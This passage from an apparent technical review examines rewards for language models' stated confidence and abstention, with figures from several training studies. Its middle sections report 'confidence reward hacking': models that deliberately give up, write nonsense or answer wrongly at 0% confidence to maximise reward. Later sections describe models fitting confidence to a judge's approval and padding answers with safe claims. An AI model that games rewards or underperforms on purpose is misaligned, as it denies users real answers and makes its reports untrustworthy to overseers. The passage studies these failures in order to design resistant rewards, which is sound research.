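With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 and the average score for answering is 4p − 3. Answering loses 0.6 points on average if p is 60%, breaks even at 75% and gains 0.6 at 90%. The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

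Giving credit for abstaining produces the same decisions as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering is again worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. Some school and university entrance exams have long used one of these two methods, and candidates learn the rules in advance.

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple way to reduce errors. Four models each answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether their two answers agreed. A model kept its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table gives the results when no penalty was announced. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

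| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty.

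Announcing the penalty made the models more careful. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included a one-point penalty for wrong answers, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still not careful enough at announced penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

### From thresholds to a scoring rule

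A single threshold t shows only whether a model puts its chance of being right above or below t. As with LACIE's accept-or-reject listener, the model has no reason to distinguish 76% from 99% when the threshold is 75%. But if someone asked the same question at every threshold, the threshold at which an ideal model stopped answering would reveal its chance of being right.

A stated confidence c can replace all those questions. A program treats the model as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it, then adds up the payments, with a weight w(t) for each threshold:

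f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt if the answer is right

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt if it is wrong

Raising c slightly brings in one more threshold, which changes the expected payment at the rate w(c)·(p − c)/(1 − c). If every threshold has some positive weight, the expected payment rises while c is below p and falls once c is above it. It is therefore highest only at c = p, so the total is strictly proper.

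The simplest choice is w = 1. A right answer then earns c, and a wrong answer earns c + ln(1 − c), since the integral of t/(1 − t) from 0 to c is −c − ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this pair the Brier-log hybrid.

Another choice is w = 2(1 − t), which gives less weight to high thresholds. The factor 1 − t cancels the denominator of the penalty, so a right answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

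and a wrong one earns −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². This is the reward that RLCR uses.

| Stated confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1: payment if right | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| w = 1: payment if wrong | −0.19 | −0.50 | −1.40 | −3.62 |
| w = 1: average when the chance is 70% | 0.29 | **0.34** | 0.21 | −0.39 |
| w = 2(1 − t): payment if right | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| w = 2(1 − t): payment if wrong | −0.25 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
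| w = 2(1 − t): average when the chance is 70% | 0.45 | **0.49** | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Both rewards are highest at the honest 70%, but they penalize misstated confidence differently. With w = 1, saying 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while saying 50% lowers it by only 0.05, because thresholds near 100% carry very large penalties. RLCR's reward falls by 0.04 in either case. Under both rewards, an answer given with zero confidence earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, the same as an abstention.

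### Training on thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both announced thresholds and stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers.

Wu and colleagues first put the preprint's sentence in each training prompt, with t drawn at random between 0 and 1. In tests on AIME 2024, the model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. They attribute the failure to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may have contributed, since a wrong answer loses 99 points at t = 0.99, and the average penalty over evenly spread thresholds is infinite. They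 used GRPO, which rescales rewards and would offset part of this.

They then had the model state a confidence and gave it the average reward over all thresholds. Before averaging, they rescaled the rewards so that a right answer always got 1, a wrong answer −1, and abstaining 2t − 1. This multiplies the original rewards by 2(1 − t), so weighting all thresholds equally gives RLCR's reward rather than the hybrid. A second version gave more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a capped log score with a bonus for right answers.

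A third method does not require the model to state its confidence. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict an answer's reward by minimizing squared error. With a right-or-wrong reward, the critic therefore learns to estimate the chance that the answer is right.

The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) here is smoothed, so it doesn't depend on how researchers group the answers.

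| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence when right ÷ when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| RLCR-type reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Capped log reward | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 1.2 |

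Both confidence rewards greatly improved calibration and discrimination without lowering accuracy. The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 solved many more problems and had a slightly lower ECE.

The last column restates the paper's main measure, "SNR gain". Wu and colleagues define it as the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model abstains below a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds. An answer stated at 80% confidence is kept at 80% of the thresholds, so the measure amounts to comparing the model's average confidence in right answers with its average confidence in wrong ones. It doesn't measure calibration, because halving every stated confidence would leave it unchanged.

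The evidence that the skill transfers to other subjects is weaker. On SimpleQA, the model with the RLCR-type reward got only 5.8% of questions right, and its ECE was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. Wu and colleagues point out that this is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. But ECE and accuracy together imply that the small model's average confidence was still about 52%. Its average Brier deduction was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always stating 50% confidence. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence of transfer.

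The same study trained confidence in individual steps of a solution, using only the final answer as a check. One version multiplied the steps' confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution, and another took the lowest. Neither reward is strictly proper for a single step. Under multiplication, confidences of 90% and 50% on two steps earn the same reward as 50% and 90%. Under the minimum, every step except the least certain can have any higher confidence without changing the reward. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, AUROC for steps still rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with multiplication and to 0.79 with the minimum.

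### Who sets the threshold?

The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Benchmark designers can't know every use of an answer, and a hidden penalty would favour whichever model happened to have the right level of caution. Announcing the confidence threshold for answering avoids this problem even if the number is arbitrary, because the same model can then do best at every threshold.

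However, users rarely state a threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without one are closer to real use. A model could learn to obey stated penalties on tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. When the user gives no threshold, stating a confidence level works better, since readers can apply their own thresholds after seeing the answer.

The preprint objects that numerical confidence can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." The journal version adds that some people ignore low-confidence warnings, so it may be safer to withhold the answer. But in the capital-city experiment, almost nobody relied on answers with the most doubtful wording.

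### Would users accept more abstention?

With the consistency check, GPT-5 left 44% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. Per 100 questions, it lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favourable trade-off, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones. Even that is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

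People may not judge abstentions this way when they rate answers. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed many factual errors, so they saw the downside of each refusal but often not of a confident mistake. SimpleQA's questions are also obscure, and a model with the same abstention threshold would decline far fewer everyday questions.

### Benchmarks or human preferences?

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores shape models even when nobody trains on them directly, because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Their experiment shows which scores would favour a cautious model, but it doesn't measure how much those scores influence developers' decisions. Accuracy doesn't determine every decision, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

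Preference training could discourage abstention even if every benchmark changed. Movva and colleagues found that voters on LMArena heavily marked down cautious answers. Pressure from preferences and benchmarks can combine in WildBench, a benchmark that uses real conversations and has language models grade the replies. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

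An announced penalty for wrong answers works directly as a reward when a program can check the answers. Otherwise, annotators or a reward model would first have to identify which answers are wrong.

### What benchmark makers and developers have adopted

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from leaderboards they checked in June 2025. Nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". Only WildBench gave partial credit. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports calibration error, but its main score is accuracy. SimpleQA records abstentions separately from errors, yet developers often quote only its accuracy, contrary to its creators' intentions.

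According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. They consider this arguably better than rewarding every guess, but think the threshold is too low for some uses and too high for others.

OpenAI's clearest commitments are in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from errors. The December 2025 version ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking doesn't determine when a model should abstain, because it is compatible with any confidence threshold between 0 and 100%. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a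 section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the next version, published on October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A strictly proper reward for stated confidence would serve that aim, but the principle is too broad to settle how heavily training should penalise a confident mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet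 fully reflect" it.

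## Models that game the confidence reward, and training that distorts it

When the same reward trains both a model's answer and its stated confidence, the model can change its chance of being right as well as its report of that chance. It may then give up on questions it could have answered, or deliberately answer them wrongly, because a failure it can be sure of gets more reward than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It differs from saying "I don't know" when the model has no idea of the answer, which is what developers intend.

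### Why a wrong answer can earn the most

A model can earn the maximum Brier score, zero, by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence in it. The rule deducts q² for a wrong answer stated at confidence q, so it deducts nothing at 0%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated at 70%, averages −0.21. The log score has the same weakness, since a wrong answer at 0% earns ln 1 = 0. A right answer stated at 100% also earns zero under both rules, but a model can seldom be sure of being right.

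Damani and colleagues took a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it using only a Brier score as the reward for everything it wrote, including the answer. Accuracy fell to zero because the model wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier score and an ECE of 0.00. Accuracy stayed at 62% when they applied the reward only to the analysis and confidence, much as Rewarding Doubt does.

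### What a reward needs to resist hacking

Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that trains answers and confidence together:

- **Interpretability:** higher stated confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- **Proper scoring:** stating the true chance of being right maximises the expected reward.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest report rises with the chance of being right, so a model never gains by making its answers worse.

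They also prove that any proper rule satisfies the first condition, which leaves two. Their main theorem shows that a proper reward meets these two, and so resists hacking, exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence.

The reason is the slope of an honest model's expected reward, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), where p is the chance that its answer is right and f and g are again the rewards for right and wrong answers. Under a proper rule, this slope is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the difference is smallest at zero confidence. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, so an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward.

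The Brier score alone fails this check because, at zero confidence, it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR adds 1 for a correct answer, so both rewards are 0 and it only just passes.

A model that games its reward can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model that honestly reports its confidence earns more reward when its chance of being right is 10% than when it is 30%. A model with a 30% chance could then make a real attempt a third of the time, write gibberish otherwise, and always state 10%. It would be right 10% of the time, as stated, and earn the higher reward.

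### The break-even points

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer minus k times the Brier deduction. An honest attempt earns p − k·p(1 − p) on average, while giving up at 0% confidence earns nothing. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if

p > 1 − 1/k.

With k = 1, as in RLCR, any attempt with some chance of success beats giving up. With k = 2, the chance of success must exceed 50%, and with k = 4, it must exceed 75%. If the reward instead adds an unscaled log score to the point for correctness, an honest attempt with chance p of success earns p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above about 65%.

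| Expected reward for an honest attempt | 10% chance | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare Brier score | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + log score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
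| Giving up at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the doubled Brier term, the reward for honest confidence is lowest when the model has a 25% chance of being correct. A model with a 40% chance would get a higher reward by giving up completely, but a lower one by becoming slightly less accurate. Training might therefore not find this loophole unless the model already sometimes writes "unknown", which gives the algorithm something to reinforce.

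With a bounded scoring rule, some bonus for correctness is always large enough, but these break-even points show that a developer still has to use one that is. The doubled Brier score, which is bounded, deducts 2 from a right answer at zero confidence and nothing from a wrong one, so a bonus of 1 covers only half of the difference. A log score with confidence limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as in Rewarding Doubt, would need a bonus of about 6.9.

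The penalty for confident errors doesn't need a limit either. In the Brier-log hybrid, it grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%, but the hybrid still passes the check because it gives zero reward at zero confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong.

A developer might even want a model to give up on answers that are unlikely to be correct. Tan and colleagues build rewards for this purpose by subtracting from f and g their values at a chosen confidence t. With RLCR's reward, an honest attempt then earns (p − t)² on average, while giving up by submitting a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns t². The attempt earns more only when p is above 2t, so a developer who wants the model to give up below 50% should set t to 25%.

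### Hacking in trained models

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on four datasets, with a separate run for each reward. In HotpotQA-Modified, two of the ten passages are removed from every question. Easy questions keep both passages needed for the answer, and medium questions keep one. Hard questions keep neither, so the model must rely on what it already knows. An abstention counts as a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy after training.

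| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | HotpotQA | BigMath: hard | DeepMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Bare Brier score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bare log score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
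| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% | 31.4% | 42.6% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 64.4% | 31.7% | 29.2% |

The bare scores destroyed accuracy everywhere. Adding a point for correctness to the doubled Brier score or the log score still left a partial loophole. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model used it most on the hardest questions. With the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model often answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, though not always consistently. On one question, it gave up in six of eight attempts.

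Multiplying the log score by 0.19 (1 ÷ ln 202) closed the loophole, as the theory predicts. Even at the lowest confidence the model could state, about 0.5%, a right answer then earned slightly more than a wrong one.

The theory is less reliable at predicting where hacking will appear. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier score barely changed accuracy, although the model solved only about a third of the hard problems. On DeepMath, which has harder problems overall, the same reward drove accuracy to zero even on the easy ones. This may be because the model responds partly to the difficulty of the whole dataset. When trained for correctness alone, it answered about two thirds of the questions correctly on BigMath and HotpotQA, where hacking was slight, and fewer than half on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified. Four datasets are too few to settle this, and Tan and colleagues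 leave the question open.

To measure how often two other models gave up instead of attempting an answer, a language model judged whether each of their responses to the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions was an abstention.

| Reward | Qwen 3 (4B): right | Gave up | Gemma 4 (E2B): right | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 26.6% | 9.3% | 41.7% |
| Correctness only | 21.3% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 0.3% |
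| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 18.9% | 25.1% | 21.0% | 3.3% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 13.8% | 52.6% | 6.7% | 67.3% |
| Correctness + log score | 10.5% | 66.4% | 18.1% | 9.1% |
| Bare Brier score | 0.1% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

Gemma is an exception to the theory, because it hardly exploited the log version, which has the higher break-even point. It trained for only 60 steps, compared with 200 for Qwen 3, so it may not have had time to learn the exploit.

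Under RLCR's reward, Qwen 3 still gave up on a quarter of the hard questions, almost as often as before training. Giving up isn't reward hacking, because it never earns more than an honest attempt. But an attempt with a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 on average, so the reward does little to discourage giving up.

Tan and colleagues warn that a rise in overall accuracy could hide selective hacking. Qwen 3 trained with the log version gave up on two thirds of the hard questions, but its average accuracy across the three difficulty levels rose from 31% before training to 33% because it improved on the easy ones. Tracking accuracy and abstentions separately for each difficulty level would reveal the problem.

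### Why RLCR's log version behaved on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues found that models trained with the log score gamed the reward in an artificial task but not on real questions. In the artificial task, Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and predicted the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. After training with the Brier version of the reward, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. After training with the log version, it answered "−1" at 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration.

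The break-even point explains this result: an honest prediction needs about a 65% chance of being right to beat giving up. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely, even an option drawn five times in a row has only a 60% chance of coming up next, so the model should always give up in this task.

They then trained the same model with the log version on HotpotQA questions with missing passages. On test questions with all the necessary passages, it got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Its average accuracy on six unfamiliar datasets was 53.6%, about the same as with a right-or-wrong reward, so it had clearly not collapsed. However, these results don't show whether it gave up more often when passages were missing, which is where Tan and colleagues saw the largest relative drop.

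Missing passages can't explain the whole disagreement, because accuracy with the log version in Tan and colleagues' experiment also fell to 20.2% on questions that kept both necessary passages. Their model had 3 billion parameters rather than 7 billion, and they first fine-tuned it to follow the answer format. Damani and colleagues suspect that hacking depends on both the data and the model's size.

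### Safe rewards can still slow learning

Rewards that pass the check differ in whether they penalise overstated or understated confidence more. Besides the Brier-log hybrid, which is harsher on overstatement, Tan and colleagues tested two families of rewards that can be harsher on either error. The trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the direction the reward penalised less. Models became more confident under rewards that were lenient towards overstatement and less confident under the hybrid.

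But on the hard DeepMath problems, training with the hybrid gave an accuracy of only 29.2%, compared with 39.8% with RLCR's reward and 41.9% with a reward for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that large penalties at high confidence lead the algorithm to reinforce low-confidence responses. These are less often right, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from.

### How GRPO can undo a proper rule

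Even when honesty earns the most on average, training helps only if the algorithm follows that average. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, all sampled for the same question, by giving it an "advantage":

(reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with positive advantages, meaning rewards above the group's average. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to keep the size of the updates stable. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division also makes models badly overconfident when they forecast chance events.

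The problem arises because every forecast in a group faces the same outcome. Suppose the forecasts cluster around a value q₀, with a spread of s. If the event happens, the rewards rise with the forecast at a slope of f′(q₀), so their standard deviation is about f′(q₀)·s. Dividing by it cancels the slope, and a forecast of q gets an advantage of about (q − q̄)/s, where q̄ is the group's average forecast. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards fall at a different slope, but the division cancels that slope too, leaving −(q − q̄)/s. With a true chance p, the average advantage is

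p·(q − q̄)/s − (1 − p)·(q − q̄)/s = (2p − 1)·(q − q̄)/s.

This is the linear rule, which isn't proper because the division has made the gain when the event happens equal to the loss when it doesn't. A proper rule needs them to be in the ratio 1 − q to q. The derivation doesn't depend on the log score, so it also applies to the Brier score.

Three forecasts of an event with a 70% chance show the effect. The scores are log scores.

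| Forecast | Score minus group average, if yes | If no | Average | After division, if yes | If no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | −0.029 | +0.066 | −0.0003 | −1.23 | +1.21 | −0.50 |
| 70% | 0.000 | +0.001 | **+0.0006** | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 72% | +0.028 | −0.068 | −0.0003 | +1.22 | −1.24 | **+0.48** |

The honest forecast has the highest average before the division, but the 72% forecast has the highest afterwards. The next group will probably contain higher forecasts, with the highest again doing best.

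Bereket and Leskovec found almost no bias at the start of training, when forecasts range over the whole scale and the rewards therefore have a similar spread whether or not the event happens. The bias appears once the forecasts concentrate around a value other than 50%, and it grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

### Which algorithms stay calibrated

Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with three methods that don't divide by the spread. One was GRPO without that division. The others were RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, and PPO, which subtracts a reward predicted by a second network. All four used the log score.

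In an artificial test, a very simple model learned the chance of a "yes" in each of 20 categories. In a biological test that used results from real experiments, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a group of other genes.

| Algorithm | Artificial test: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
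| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the artificial test, the model trained with GRPO ended up outputting 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. This is the best policy under the linear rule. If true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster following this policy is right 75% of the time, with an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.75, almost exactly the measured values.

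All four algorithms predicted the more likely outcome equally well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The problem was visible in the log score. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training. Stopping earlier would have limited the damage, but Bereket and Leskovec continued training to see where the model would settle.

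The bias is weaker when the model chooses its own answers, because a group can then contain both right and wrong ones. The rewards in a group are all divided by the same number, so the division doesn't change the ratio between gains and losses within that group. If every answer in a group is the same, the bias returns. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both removed the division, so this bias doesn't affect their results.

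### Forecasting real events

A few months earlier, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had run into the same problem with the Brier score in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and stated a probability. It saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each, because repeating them would have let it memorise the outcomes.

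With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Some events are nearly certain, so extreme forecasts aren't always wrong. But the model gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference, after reasoning that this was very unlikely.

Without the division, some responses mixed Chinese with English or broke into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for nonsense and missing explanations. They also trained on about 100,000 more questions, most of them generated automatically, and tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline instead of dividing. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions.

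| Forecaster | Average Brier deduction | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, though only the ReMax version had a significantly better Brier score. Neither was nearly as accurate as the market. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the model worked from information collected in advance, so the reward didn't teach it to search for better evidence.

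*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasts against the market price instead of the event's outcome, which depends partly on chance. If the price is m, every forecast q in the group earns m·ln q + (1 − m)·ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = m. GRPO divides these rewards by their standard deviation, but this doesn't change which forecast scores highest, so it doesn't distort the incentive here. However, the model learns to match the market, including its mistakes.

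### An improper reward that trains honest probabilities

The training algorithm can also correct a reward that looks improper. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models that give a probability to each of several options. The model picks an option at random according to those probabilities. Its reward is 1 for a right option or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave that option.

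If the model stated that probability as a separate choice, its best report would be zero, because a lower number always earns more. But the algorithm, REINFORCE, uses the reward only to make the chosen option more or less likely. Suppose an option has a 70% chance of being right and the model gives it 90%. Picking it earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so training lowers its probability. At 60%, picking it would earn +0.1 on average and training would raise its probability, so the probability settles at 70%.

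Antunes and colleagues show that the average update is exactly half the update from training directly on the Brier score. They credit this observation to the developer of an open-source model. They use direct training because it reaches the same optimum with less noise.

### One confidence for every answer

A model can also score fairly well by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't show readers which answers to doubt. A strictly proper rule penalises this, but the penalty may be small. Under the Brier score, it equals the variance across questions in the model's chance of being right.

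RLCR's results on HotpotQA show how little reward a model gains by varying its confidence from question to question. At an accuracy of 62.1%, always claiming 100% confidence would earn an average reward of 0.24, and always claiming 62% would earn 0.39. The trained model earned about 0.41. Always claiming 62% would thus have captured about 85% of the trained model's improvement over always claiming 100%, although its AUROC would have been 0.5 instead of 0.69.

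Damani and colleagues trained one model's confidence separately, after its answers, and that model came close to this strategy. Its AUROC was barely above chance, and its average Brier deduction was 0.24. A constant confidence of 62% would have done at least as well. The RLCR model varied its confidence, mostly between 40% and 80%, and its more confident answers were more often right.

Tan and colleagues saw some runs of Qwen 2.5 (3B) settle on a confidence of about 10% for hundreds of training steps, even as accuracy improved. In one example, the model correctly named the company behind the television series *The Grand Tour*, explained that the answer came directly from a source, and gave its confidence as 10 out of 100. It had probably read the scale as 0 to 10. RLCR's reward could reinforce this misreading in an overconfident model. At an accuracy of 40%, the average reward is 0.07 for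 always stating 10% and -0.14 for always stating 95%. Stating 40% would raise it to 0.16, but the model had stopped trying intermediate figures. The same thing happened in a run that rewarded only correctness, so incentives can't be the full explanation. When the researchers repeated the runs, most behaved normally.

### Padding an answer with safe claims

In a long answer, the model also chooses which claims to make. According to Tan and colleagues, a method by Zhang and colleagues attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards it with a log score based on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. A rule like this can give honest confidence the highest expected score on every sentence without encouraging the model to say anything useful.

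Suppose a biography makes four claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, and states that confidence. Its average Brier deduction is 0.21. Adding four obvious claims at 99%, such as that the person was born and went to school, gives the reader almost no new information but lowers the average deduction to 0.11. It also raises the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.78, because the obvious claims have higher confidence and are more often right.

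Adding a point for correctness strengthens the incentive, because an honest claim then earns p² on average and the safest claim earns the most. The best-effort condition stops a model from choosing wrong answers to a fixed question, but it encourages easy claims when the model chooses what to write about. If the reward is summed over claims, each safe sentence adds to the total, so longer answers earn more.

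The less precise claims in Band and colleagues' biographies may be a mild example. The researchers didn't measure how much of this vagueness came from the reward, and the model had already learned from summaries that hedged uncertain details.

Their reward offers some protection against padding, because it scores a reader's forecast of the answer to a specific question. A safe claim doesn't raise the reward unless it helps the reader answer that question. Other developers could get a similar effect by deciding in advance which facts an answer should cover and counting each missing fact as a failure.

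## When a person or a model decides what counts as correct

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. If someone asks for a summary of a contract or advice about a rash, a developer who wants to reward honest confidence has to ask a judge, either a person or another model, whether the answer is right. The reward then depends on the judge's verdict rather than on whether the answer is actually right.

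### The best report is the chance of approval

Let b be the chance that the judge approves an answer. A model that states confidence q expects

b·f(q) + (1 − b)·g(q),

which is the usual formula with b in place of p. Under a strictly proper rule, the model therefore earns the most by stating b, the chance that the judge will approve, whatever the chance that the answer is right.

The difference between the two depends on the judge's mistakes. If the judge rejects a share e₁ of right answers and approves a share e₀ of wrong ones, then

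b = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀.

If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and approves 10% of incorrect ones, an answer with a 90% chance of being correct has an 82% chance of being approved (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A model that correctly estimates the 90% chance therefore does best by reporting 82%. The table gives the best report for this judge and two others.

| Chance of being right | 10% | 50% | 90% |
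|---|---|---|---|
| Judge errs 10% of the time both ways | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Judge rejects 10% of right answers, approves 50% of wrong ones | 54% | 70% | 86% |
| Judge approves 90% of all answers, right or wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first judge does limited harm because the reports move towards 50% but keep their order, and a developer who knew the error rates could convert them back. The second judge is more like the crowdworkers who missed most errors in assertive text, and the model exaggerates most on the answers most likely to be wrong. The third judge's verdicts carry no information about the truth, so the model scores best by always saying 90%.

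### Persuasion raises the reward

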